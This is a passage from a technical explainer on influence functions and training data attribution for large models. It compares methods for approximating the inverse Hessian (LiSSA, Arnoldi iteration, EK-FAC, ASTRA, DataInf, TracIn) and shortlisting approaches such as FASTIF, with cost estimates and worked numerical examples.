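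The tool can do this because it builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows, much as a dictionary sorts words. A computer can find a phrase in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. Even with 4.6 trillion positions, this takes only about 42 checks. An influence function can't use one sorted list of training examples this way, because their order of influence is different for every query.

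A passage that matches a model's response may not have influenced it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the matching documents caused the response, and they regard influence functions as intractable for training sets of this size. Their tool provides a kind of training-data explanation within seconds, but not the kind that an influence function provides.

It is less clear whether ordinary users want such explanations. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed six people who developed machine learning models and four who used them, in areas such as health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles. None had come across training data attribution before. Two of the users had little interest in training data, and another was curious about how the model worked but too busy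 to look into it. The developers were much more interested, because they often traced a model's mistakes to problems in the data. We can't conclude much about chatbot users in general from ten people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts in 2023. Still, the interviews suggest that developers fixing a model's mistakes are a more likely audience.

Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 31 model developers, who tried out a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The developers could choose how many training examples to see, up to ten. They chose ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one or two. Showing ten examples instead of one adds almost no computation, because a full ranking already contains the top ten.

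The developers disagreed more about what to ask about each example. Some wanted to know the effect of removing it, others the effect of changing its label or giving it more weight. Influence scores cover removal and extra weight, but a label change takes more computation. Koh and Liang's formula for a changed training example replaces the old gradient with the difference between the new gradient and the old one. Computing both gradients for every example would lengthen the 29-hour pass to 58 hours.

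Developers can also share a pass between queries more easily than chatbot users can. Some developers in the survey pointed out that a single error may be a symptom of a wider problem, and wanted to look at similar errors together. A developer with fifty related errors could submit them in one batch and leave it running overnight, if the pass took hours rather than days. But someone testing one guess after another would want each answer sooner. The survey covered which actions, measures and numbers of examples developers chose, but not how long they would wait. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) likewise found that researchers hadn't looked into interaction and usability.

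When attribution is used to pay the owners of training data, throughput matters more than latency. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, imagine compensating a publisher such as the *New York Times* according to its effect on each response. No user has to wait for that calculation, but a popular model may answer billions of queries, so the amount of computation per query matters a great deal. Ma and Nyarko therefore want to do as much of the work as possible in advance, and consider even one gradient per query prohibitive. That limit seems too strict for explanations on request, since the query's gradient takes only about a tenth of a second in our example. It is more reasonable if every response needs an attribution, because computing a gradient takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model forward over the same text.

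Investigators looking into an incident can usually wait longest for an explanation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using training data attribution to trace safety failures to particular training content, and lists poor scalability as one of the obstacles. In robotics, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) separates urgent work from work that can wait. One set of methods monitors a running robot for signs of imminent failure. Influence functions then trace the robot's successes and failures to the human demonstrations in its training data. This helps developers decide which demonstrations to keep, and a day's delay in that work would matter little.

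For an audit of a large language model, the total computation can be a bigger obstacle than the wait. Our example uses a billion training tokens, fewer than the 1.6 billion that the Allen Institute used for just the final stage of training one of its models, after pretraining. Searching all 4.6 trillion of that model's training tokens would take about 15 years on one accelerator, even if the model had 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. With a thousand accelerators, that search would take five or six days. An investigator might accept that delay, especially if one pass could cover every suspicious response, but would need all thousand accelerators the whole time.

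## How can the inverse Hessian be approximated or avoided?

In the 7-billion-parameter example, an iterative solver took about nine minutes to find $s_q=H^{-1}g_q$ for one query, and computing the training gradients took 29 hours. Eliminating this solve would therefore shorten the wait for a single answer by about half a percent. None of the known shortcuts for the inverse removes the pass over the training set by itself. They are still useful when there are many queries, because each query needs its own solve, while many queries can share one pass. Fifty queries would add more than seven hours of solving to the 29. However, a poor approximation of the inverse can rank the wrong examples highest.

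### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

A Hessian-vector product is the Hessian multiplied by some vector $v$. The result has one entry per parameter, so it takes up no more room than a gradient, even when the Hessian itself would fill exabytes. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv=\frac{d}{dr}\nabla L(\theta+rv)\bigg|_{r=0}\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\delta v)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\delta}$$

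The approximation on the right needs only two gradients, one at the trained parameters and one a small distance $\delta$ away. Koh and Liang instead used an exact method that Pearlmutter published in 1994. One way to compute the exact product is to take the inner product of the gradient with $v$, which is a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the parameters. Differentiating a single number takes only a few times as long as computing it, however many parameters there are, so the exact product takes a small multiple of the time needed for one gradient.

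For example, take the loss $\theta_1^2\theta_2$ at $\theta=(1,2)$, with $v=(1,1)$. The gradient is $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$, and its inner product with $v$ is $2\theta_1\theta_2+\theta_1^2$. Differentiating that gives $(2\theta_2+2\theta_1,\ 2\theta_1)=(6,2)$. Multiplying the full Hessian, with rows $(4,2)$ and $(2,0)$, by $v$ gives the same answer, and with only two parameters it takes no more work.

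### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

To find $H^{-1}v$ from such products, we can minimize $\tfrac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$ over $t$. The gradient of this function is $Ht-v$, which is zero exactly when $t=H^{-1}v$. Conjugate gradients approaches the minimum in steps, with each direction chosen so that it doesn't undo progress along earlier ones. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, though Koh and Liang note that fewer usually give a good approximation.

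Each step of conjugate gradients is slow because it multiplies by the full Hessian, which is averaged over every training example. In our example, one step would take about as long as computing all the training gradients, or 29 hours. Using a random sample of examples at each step would be faster, but the Hessian would then change between steps, and the rule for choosing directions assumes that it stays the same. Grosse and colleagues give this as the reason people seldom use conjugate gradients for influence functions on neural networks.

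Koh and Liang's faster alternative was LiSSA, short for "Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm", which tolerates sampling. It rests on the geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\cdots$$

and the same holds for a matrix if its curvatures all lie between 0 and 1. To add up the series, LiSSA starts with $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+(I-\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1}$$

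where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example, or of a small batch. On average, $r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$, and each step takes one Hessian-vector product.

The number of steps needed depends on the flattest directions. With $a=0.5$, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and comes within 1% of the right answer after six steps. With $a=0.01$, it needs about 460. The flat directions converge last, and the inverse Hessian weights them most heavily.

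If LiSSA runs for $t$ steps and the results of $r$ repeats are averaged to reduce noise, the total work for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters is on the order of $rtp+np$. The first term is for the solver, and the second is for the pass over the training gradients, which LiSSA does not reduce. Koh and Liang ran 10 repeats of 5,000 steps on the MNIST digits. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 training images, so the solver gave accurate estimates without using every image.

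Other models need other settings, and a bad choice can make LiSSA diverge. The general form of the recursion includes a scale $\alpha$ and damping $\lambda$:

$$r_j=v+\left(I-\alpha(\tilde H_j+\lambda I)\right)r_{j-1}$$

with $\alpha r_j$ as the final answer. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, show how to choose the scale, the batch size and the number of steps from two properties of the curvature. One is its largest value in any direction, $\lambda_{\max}$, and the other is its trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Hessian-vector products with random vectors are enough to estimate both.

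The scale should be about $1/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda)$, since a larger one causes overshooting in the steepest direction. The batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by $\lambda_{\max}$, and the number of steps should be a small multiple of $1/(\alpha\lambda)$. Klochkov and Liu calculated these settings for five models, using damping of 5.0.

| Model | Parameters | Largest curvature | Largest safe scale | Smallest batch | Fewest steps |
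|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT (text) | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 (text) | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral (text) | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The batches for the language models are shorter than a typical passage, so one passage per step is enough, but ResNet-18 needs more than one image per step. Klochkov and Liu found that batches of 10 converged more slowly than batches of 100 or 200 even after they averaged ten runs, so extra runs don't fully make up for batches that are too small.

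By these figures, LiSSA would take two to four minutes per query in our 7-billion-parameter example, if each step takes as long as one gradient. But cutting the damping from 5 to 0.05 raises the number of steps for Mistral to about 200,000, which would take nearly six hours. Klochkov and Liu suggest using LiSSA mainly as a standard for checking methods that need less computation.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

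Damping adds the same amount to the curvature in every direction, which hardly changes the weight the inverse Hessian gives to high-curvature directions but can greatly reduce the weight it gives to flat ones. With damping of 5, a direction with curvature 5,000 gets a weight of 1/5,005, almost the same as before, while a direction with curvature 0.001 drops from a weight of 1,000 to about 0.2. Directions with curvature far below the damping all get nearly the same weight, as they would if the Hessian were left out. Heavy damping therefore makes the solver fast and stable partly by moving the score towards a plain inner product of gradients.

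Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps has almost the same effect as adding about $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With a scale $\alpha$ of 0.0002, stopping after 1,000 steps adds about 5. Running fewer steps to save time may therefore also change which examples rank highest.

Damping also has to outweigh any negative curvature, and Klochkov and Liu point out that the negative curvatures of a neural network are not always small. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the model's outputs on an example are $f_1,f_2,\dots$ and $J$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, the Hessian of the loss on that example has two parts:

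$$\nabla^2L=J^\top(\nabla_f^2L)\,J+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k}\nabla^2f_k$$

The Hessian is the sum of two parts, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and one from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part. Common losses are convex in the outputs, so this matrix is positive semidefinite, and any positive damping makes it invertible.

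Suppose a model has one parameter, its output is $\theta^2$, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The second derivative of the loss is $4\theta^2 + 2(\theta^2 - 1)$, and the Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first term. At $\theta=0.5$, the terms are 1 and −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5 while the Gauss-Newton value is 1. At $\theta=1$, the model fits perfectly, the second term is zero, and both values are 4. The approximation is thus most accurate for examples that the model already fits well.

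*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that dropping the second part can also discard useful information. Many networks are piecewise linear, and in these the second part is zero within each layer but can be nonzero between parameters in different layers.

The Gauss-Newton matrix makes the inverse safer to compute but no faster, because it is as large as the Hessian. It also changes what the score estimates, which Grosse and colleagues treat as the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the parameters change when training continues from their trained values with slightly more weight on one example and penalties for changing the outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters. Unlike the classical derivation, this definition makes sense for a network that never reached a minimum. But it only describes changes close to the trained parameters, and Grosse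 and colleagues leave open how well it reflects what would happen in a full training run.

### Keeping only the directions with the most curvature

LiSSA starts its computation from scratch for every query. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) do most of the computation once by finding and storing the directions with the most curvature.

They use a method called Arnoldi iteration. If we multiply a random vector by the Hessian again and again, it turns towards the directions with the largest curvature, because each multiplication stretches it most along those. Arnoldi iteration keeps the whole sequence of vectors and subtracts from each new one whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. After 200 steps, this gives a matrix of only about 200 by 200 that approximates the Hessian within the space those vectors span. A computer can easily find the largest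 curvatures $\lambda_k$ of this small matrix and the matching directions $v_k$. If we keep the top $m$, the score becomes

$$\Delta_i(q)\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_i\cdot v_k)}{\lambda_k}$$

This is the earlier sum over directions, cut off after $m$ terms. It replaces the solver with $m$ inner products per gradient. Computing them doesn't require holding a full gradient in memory, which allows larger batches.

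Schioppa and colleagues compared Arnoldi iteration with LiSSA on a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, using self-influence to find training images with wrong labels. Arnoldi iteration took 353 seconds to find the directions. Scoring then took 0.2 seconds with 10 directions or 1.9 seconds with 100, while LiSSA took 4,900 seconds with only 10 steps per solution. With 10 directions, Arnoldi iteration was therefore about 25,000 times faster excluding preparation and about 14 times faster including it. The test also puts LiSSA at a disadvantage, because self-influence needs a separate solution for every example scored, while explaining one prediction needs only one.

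Arnoldi iteration was faster but somewhat less accurate than LiSSA. LiSSA scored 95.0 in average precision, where 100 means every mislabeled image ranks above every correct one. Arnoldi iteration scored 84.0 with 10 directions and 92.9 with 100 directions.

The preparation takes longer for larger models. For an image model with 300 million parameters, it took 15 hours on one four-core accelerator. Each stored direction also has as many entries as a gradient, so 100 of them would take up 1.4 terabytes in our 7-billion-parameter example. The method still requires a pass over the training set. Schioppa and colleagues scored 2.2 million pairs of translated sentences an hour on a 16-core accelerator. At that rate, their collection of 100 million pairs takes about 45 hours.

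Schioppa and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the directions of greatest curvature, even though the inverse Hessian gives these the least weight. First, errors along flat directions barely change the value of the quadratic function that $H^{-1}v$ minimizes. Second, noise in the estimated Hessian affects the result much more along flat directions. The second reason seems stronger to me, because an influence score depends on where the minimum is, and a large error in position along a flat direction may change the function's value only slightly.

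Wang and colleagues tested how much the flat directions matter. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, they restricted the solution to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower with only the steep directions and rose as they included flatter ones. They used very light damping, which gives the flat directions a lot of weight, so leaving those directions out would probably reduce the LDS less with heavier damping.

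### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps all the directions but assumes the curvature has a simple structure. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and ignores curvature between parameters in different layers, which leaves one block per layer.

Even one block can be very large. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2,359,296 weights, excluding biases. Its block has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about $5.6\times10^{12}$ entries, which take up about 11 terabytes at two bytes each.

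The layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by its weight matrix $W$ to give the output $s=Wa$. Let $d$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is $d_ia_j$. For language models and ordinary classifiers, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average product of two such gradients:

$$G_{(ij),(kl)}=\mathbb E[\,d_ia_j\,d_ka_l\,]$$

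Here $\mathbb E$ means the average over the training data. For this to hold, $d$ must come from labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions, instead of the labels in the training data. K-FAC then assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

$$\mathbb E[\,d_ia_j\,d_ka_l\,]\approx\mathbb E[a_ja_l]\;\mathbb E[d_id_k]=A_{jl}\,S_{ik}$$

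Two small matrices now determine the whole block. $A$ has $768^2$ entries and $S$ has $3{,}072^2$, about 10 million in total, which fit in 20 megabytes.

The inverse is just as compact. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, then multiplying it by the inverse of the block gives

$$S^{-1}VA^{-1}$$

Inverting the two factors takes about $3\times10^{10}$ operations, compared with $1.3\times10^{19}$ for the full block, and needs to be done only once. After that, each query needs two matrix multiplications per layer. In our 7-billion-parameter example, this would cut the nine minutes to roughly a second.

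The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight. On half the examples $a^2$ and $d^2$ are both 2, and on the other half both are 0. The true curvature is the average of $a^2d^2$, which is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 1. If instead $a^2$ were 2 when $d^2$ was 0, and 0 when $d^2$ was 2, the true curvature would be 0 and K-FAC would still give 1.

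EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $S$ and $w_j$ those of $A$. K-FAC takes the curvature along the direction that pairs $u_i$ with $w_j$ to be the product of their eigenvalues. EK-FAC replaces this product with

$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb E\left[(u_i^\top d\;a^\top w_j)^2\right]$$

In the one-weight example, this gives the correct value in both cases. To apply the inverse, the computer rotates $V$ into these directions, divides each entry by $\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda$, and rotates the result back. The directions can still be wrong because they come from the independence assumption.

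The correction requires more memory and another pass through the data used to fit the curvature. For our layer, the two sets of eigenvectors and the measured curvatures total 12.4 million numbers, 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. Grosse and colleagues had to split the matrices into smaller blocks for their largest models. The correction may not always be worth the extra computation and memory. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from it on small language models and used plain K-FAC.

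### How well EK-FAC works on language models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had previously applied influence functions to had 300 million. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The included layers contain most of the parameters, but some influence probably passes through the rest.

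The derivation is more complicated for a language model because each weight affects every token in a passage, so its gradient is a sum of products $d_ia_j$, one per token. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but used the full sum when measuring $\Lambda$.

To check accuracy, they compared the estimates with the PBRF for 500 random training examples at a time on small image and regression models, and ran a similar comparison with five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA throughout, and both were more accurate than a plain inner product of gradients. For ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit the curvature. This speed advantage grows with the number of queries because LiSSA has to run a new solve for each one.

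This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, but nobody checked the three larger models this way. Also, because the PBRF already includes damping and the Gauss-Newton approximation, agreement with it provides little evidence about the error from those two steps.

Computing the training gradients was still expensive. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching the whole pretraining set once would have cost millions of dollars for the language models of 2023, so they narrowed the candidates by their word overlap with the query or used the same gradients for several queries.

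### Using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver

EK-FAC's error is fixed, so more computing time doesn't reduce it. LiSSA keeps getting closer to the right answer, but slowly. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to guide each step of the solver:

$$x_j=x_{j-1}+\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[g_q-(\tilde G_j+\lambda I)\,x_{j-1}\right]$$

Here $x_j$ is the current estimate of $s_q$, $P$ is the EK-FAC curvature with its own damping $\tilde\lambda$, and $\tilde G_j$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a random batch. The expression in square brackets is zero when $x_{j-1}$ solves the equation for that batch, so it measures the remaining error. If the estimate starts at zero, $\alpha=1$, and the damping values are equal, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

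Suppose the true curvature in some direction, including damping, is 0.01, and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.02. With $\alpha=1$, an ordinary LiSSA step reduces the error in that direction by 1%, while an ASTRA step halves it. Even though EK-FAC's estimate is off by a factor of two, it makes the solver much faster.

In tests on three image data sets and one regression data set, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It was also easier to tune than the ordinary solver, because a step size of 0.01 worked in all four tests. The ordinary solver's results depended strongly on the step size, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1.

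More accurate inverses gave better attributions in almost every setting. ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over several trained models. The gain was greatest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which left more error for ASTRA to correct. The only language model in these tests was GPT-2, which is very small by current standards.

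ASTRA adds back some of the per-query work that EK-FAC removed. In our example, 200 steps would take about 20 seconds with one training example per step, and longer with larger batches. That is short compared with a 29-hour pass, but too long for a system that avoids the pass and aims to answer in a few seconds.

### A closed form for low-rank fine-tuning

People often adapt a large model to a new task by leaving its weights fixed and training a small addition to each layer. In low-rank fine-tuning, this addition is the product of two thin matrices. With a rank of 8, our 768 × 3,072 layer gets $8\times(768+3{,}072)=30{,}720$ trainable parameters, 77 times fewer than its original weights. The curvature block for these parameters is much smaller than the one for the original weights, but it still has nearly a billion entries.

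DataInf, a method from 2023, avoids both the block and the solver. It approximates each layer's curvature by the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ over the training examples, where $g_i$ is now the gradient for that layer's small addition. With damping, the matrix to invert is $\lambda I+\frac1n\sum_ig_ig_i^\top$. DataInf then changes the order of two operations, and averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

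$$\left(\lambda I+\frac1n\sum_ig_ig_i^\top\right)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\left(\lambda I+g_ig_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Each matrix on the right contains only one gradient, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse exactly. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives

$$s_q\approx\frac1\lambda\left(g_q-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{g_i\cdot g_q}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\,g_i\right)$$

where $\|g_i\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $g_i$. This needs only inner products and sums of gradients, with no iteration and no large matrix.

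Inverting before averaging makes the result inexact. With one parameter, damping of 0.1, and two training examples whose squared gradients are 0 and 2, the average squared gradient is 1, so the correct inverse is $1/1.1\approx0.91$. Averaging the two separate inverses, 10 and 0.48, gives 5.2, almost six times the correct value. The two results are equal when all the squared gradients are the same, and close when the damping is large compared with them. The error is therefore worst when a few examples have much larger gradients than the rest.

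DataInf's formula also uses the labels in the training data to measure curvature. Grosse and colleagues warn that this gives a matrix with less favorable properties than one based on labels drawn from the model's predictions. DataInf can trace a prediction only to the fine-tuning data, since the original weights don't change. It removes the solver, but the sum over $i$ requires every training gradient to calculate $s_q$, and scoring the examples requires them all again.

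### Leaving out the Hessian

The simplest option is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so that the score is the inner product $g_q\cdot g_i$. One training step on example $i$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, which lowers the query's loss by about $\eta$ times this score.

TracIn extends this idea to the whole of training. Ideally, it would add up the effect of every step that used example $i$. Because nobody stores the parameters after each step, it uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, instead:

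$$\text{TracIn}_i(q)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\eta_c\;g_q(\theta_c)\cdot g_i(\theta_c)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the parameters at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the step size there. TracIn removes the inverse Hessian but needs every training gradient at every checkpoint, so with ten checkpoints our 29-hour pass would take 12 days. It also requires the intermediate checkpoints, and developers who release a model often publish only the final one.

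The table sets out the work that each method needs in the 7-billion-parameter example, besides the gradients used to score the training examples.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | None | About 29 hours per step |
| LiSSA | Estimating two curvature properties | Two to nine minutes, or hours with light damping |
| Arnoldi iteration | About 200 Hessian-vector products on large batches | Inner products with the stored directions |
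| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Fitting and inverting small matrices for each layer | About a second |
| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | About 20 seconds or more |
| DataInf (fine-tuning only) | None | A sum over all the training gradients |
| Gradient inner product | None | None |
| TracIn | Saving checkpoints during training | A query gradient and a full scoring pass for each extra checkpoint |

Without the Hessian, a score doesn't account for how the other training examples would counteract a change in the parameters. TracIn and the plain gradient inner product give full weight to a change in a high-curvature direction, even though later training steps on other examples would largely undo it.

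Klochkov and Liu illustrate the effect with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. When they compared the sentences using only gradients from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, unrelated sentences looked more alike than when they included the inverse Hessian, so the paraphrases stood out less. They suggest that the steep directions mostly reflect grammar and common words, and the flat ones more specific content. If so, the inverse Hessian works somewhat like a search engine that gives rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar difference in their 810-million-parameter model. The top passages from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the plain inner product had no noticeable connection to it.

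Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on cases where they knew which training sentences mattered. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and picked test sentences that only the model trained with them got right. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction or fact. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, a method with a different curvature correction did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. They used compressed gradients and trained each model only once, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

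The Hessian sometimes adds very little when the goal is to find mislabeled data. In the digit test by Schioppa and colleagues, the plain inner product of gradients had an average precision of 94.0 after 5 seconds, close to LiSSA's 95.0, and TracIn with ten checkpoints reached 98.7 after 42 seconds. Curvature helped more on machine translation, where Arnoldi iteration scored 47.8 and a random projection that ignored curvature scored 31.3, with ten directions each. These tests all used self-influence, which compares each example with itself. A mislabeled example tends to have a large gradient, which alone can give it a high score. Explaining a prediction requires comparing the query with other examples, and the directions of the gradients matter much more in that comparison.

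## How can fewer training examples and parameters be checked for each prediction?

Computing gradients for a million training examples takes 29 hours in our 7-billion-parameter example. A quick search can shorten this by picking out a few thousand training examples that resemble the query, so that the influence function scores only those. The gradients can also cover fewer parameters, such as those of a single layer. Either shortcut can change the results, because an influential example may not resemble the query or may affect the model mainly through the ignored parameters.

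### FASTIF

Guo and colleagues tried a two-stage search in 2020 with a method called FASTIF. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept the first nine layers fixed, which left 14.7 million trainable parameters.

For each query, FASTIF goes through three steps:

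1. Take the model's final internal representation of the query, which is a list of numbers, and find the $k$ training examples with the closest representations. Nearest-neighbor software does this very quickly.
2. Estimate $s_q=H^{-1}g_q$ with LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used.
3. Compute the gradients of the $k$ shortlisted examples and take the inner product of each with $s_q$.

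Guo and colleagues also made the solver faster. They found that one training example per step was enough if they averaged up to four runs of 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and separate processors can do these runs at the same time. The table gives their average times for one query on V100 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Examples scored | Original solver, one GPU | Faster solver, one GPU | Faster solver, four GPUs |
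|---|---|---|---|
| All 390,000 | Over 2 hours | – | – |
| 10,000 | 14.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10.9 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Shortlisting saved by far the most time. The faster solver then saved about eight minutes with either shortlist, and the three extra GPUs saved another two to four minutes.

We can also use the table to estimate how long each gradient takes. With the original solver, the 9,000 extra examples in the longer shortlist add 3.8 minutes, or about 25 milliseconds each. At that rate, all 390,000 would take 2.7 hours, which fits the first row. With the faster solver and four GPUs, the same 9,000 examples add only 54 seconds. The solver takes nearly all of the remaining minute and a half, so a shortlist much below 10,000 saves little. A precomputed inverse such as EK-FAC would have saved more time than cutting the shortlist from 10,000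 to 1,000 did.

### How many influential examples does a shortlist catch?

To test the shortlist, Guo and colleagues scored the whole training set for 200 queries, half of which the model had answered correctly, and checked how many of the most influential examples were among the nearest neighbors. A shortlist of 50,000 contained close to 60% of them, and one of 5,000 contained about 20%. The fastest setting used only the nearest 1,000, which are all among the nearest 5,000, so its shortlist can contain no more than about 20%.

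When the model's answer was wrong, the shortlist tended to include fewer of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones. This is a problem for debugging because the harmful examples may have caused the mistake.

A more recent test used larger models and a different kind of search. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once by EK-FAC influence and once by BM25. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. The table shows their results for a one-billion-parameter model beside those for FASTIF. A random shortlist would catch a share of the influential examples about equal to the share of the training set it covers.

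| Search | Shortlist | Share of the training set | Most influential examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors (FASTIF) | 5,000 | 1.3% | About 20% |
| Nearest neighbors (FASTIF) | 50,000 | 13% | Close to 60% |
| BM25 | 1,000 | 1% | 28% |
| BM25 | 20,000 | 20% | About 65% |

The two tests give similar results even though they have little in common. Both searches do far better than chance, but they miss most of the influential examples when the shortlist is short enough to save a lot of time. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score all 100,000 documents for one prompt. At the same rate, 1,000 documents would take about 36 seconds and 20,000 would take about 12 minutes.

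Agreement between the influence and keyword rankings also varied widely around the averages, from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. Someone who sees only the final list can't tell how closely the two rankings agreed for their prompt.

### Why similarity misses influential examples

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, write the influence of training example $i$ on query $q$ as a product of three terms:

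$$I(i,q)=L_i\;S(i,q)\;L_q$$

$S$ measures how similar the two examples are under the model, and includes the inverse Hessian if the method uses one. $L_i$ and $L_q$ measure how strongly the loss on each example responds to the model's output. For logistic regression, $L_i$ is $1-p_i$ up to sign, so its magnitude is largest for examples that the model gets wrong.

A similarity search ignores $L_i$. Suppose one training example has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and the model gives its label a probability of 0.99, while another has a similarity of 0.3 and a label probability of 0.2. Multiplying each similarity by one minus the probability gives 0.009 and 0.24, so the second example is about 27 times as influential, but the first is much more likely to make the shortlist. The search also ignores the curvature.

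The search could include the loss terms. Yeh and colleagues ranked training examples directly by word overlap multiplied by the loss terms. This ranking beat last-layer influence methods on toxic comments and news articles, but not on MultiNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the label. They didn't test it for making a shortlist.

### Are the examples it finds good enough?

Missing most of the top examples matters less if the examples FASTIF does find are nearly as influential. Guo and colleagues tested this by deleting between 1 and 100 of FASTIF's highest-ranked examples and retraining the model. The query's loss generally rose when they deleted helpful examples and fell when they deleted harmful ones. The changes were about as large as when they chose examples by searching the whole training set. This is the best evidence for FASTIF, although the effect of deleting a few examples from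 390,000 is small and hard to measure precisely.

The reported correlations between FASTIF's scores and those from the full calculation are above 95%. But FASTIF scores only the examples on its shortlist, so this comparison mainly tests the faster solver.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether influential examples help to explain a prediction. An explanation makes a model "simulatable" if it helps a person predict what the model will do. Instead of a person, they used a second model, the simulator, which they trained on the same sentence pairs but with the first model's predictions as labels. They then fine-tuned the simulator on influential examples and measured whether it became better at predicting the first model's answer to the query.

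Helpful examples improved the simulator when the first model had answered correctly, and harmful examples improved it when the first model had answered wrongly. Influential examples generally had a larger effect than random ones. However, an influence function selects examples whose gradients move the model towards or away from the right answer, so training on them should move a very similar model in the same direction. The experiment is a reasonable check on the influence scores, but it doesn't show that a person who read the examples would predict the model's answers any better.

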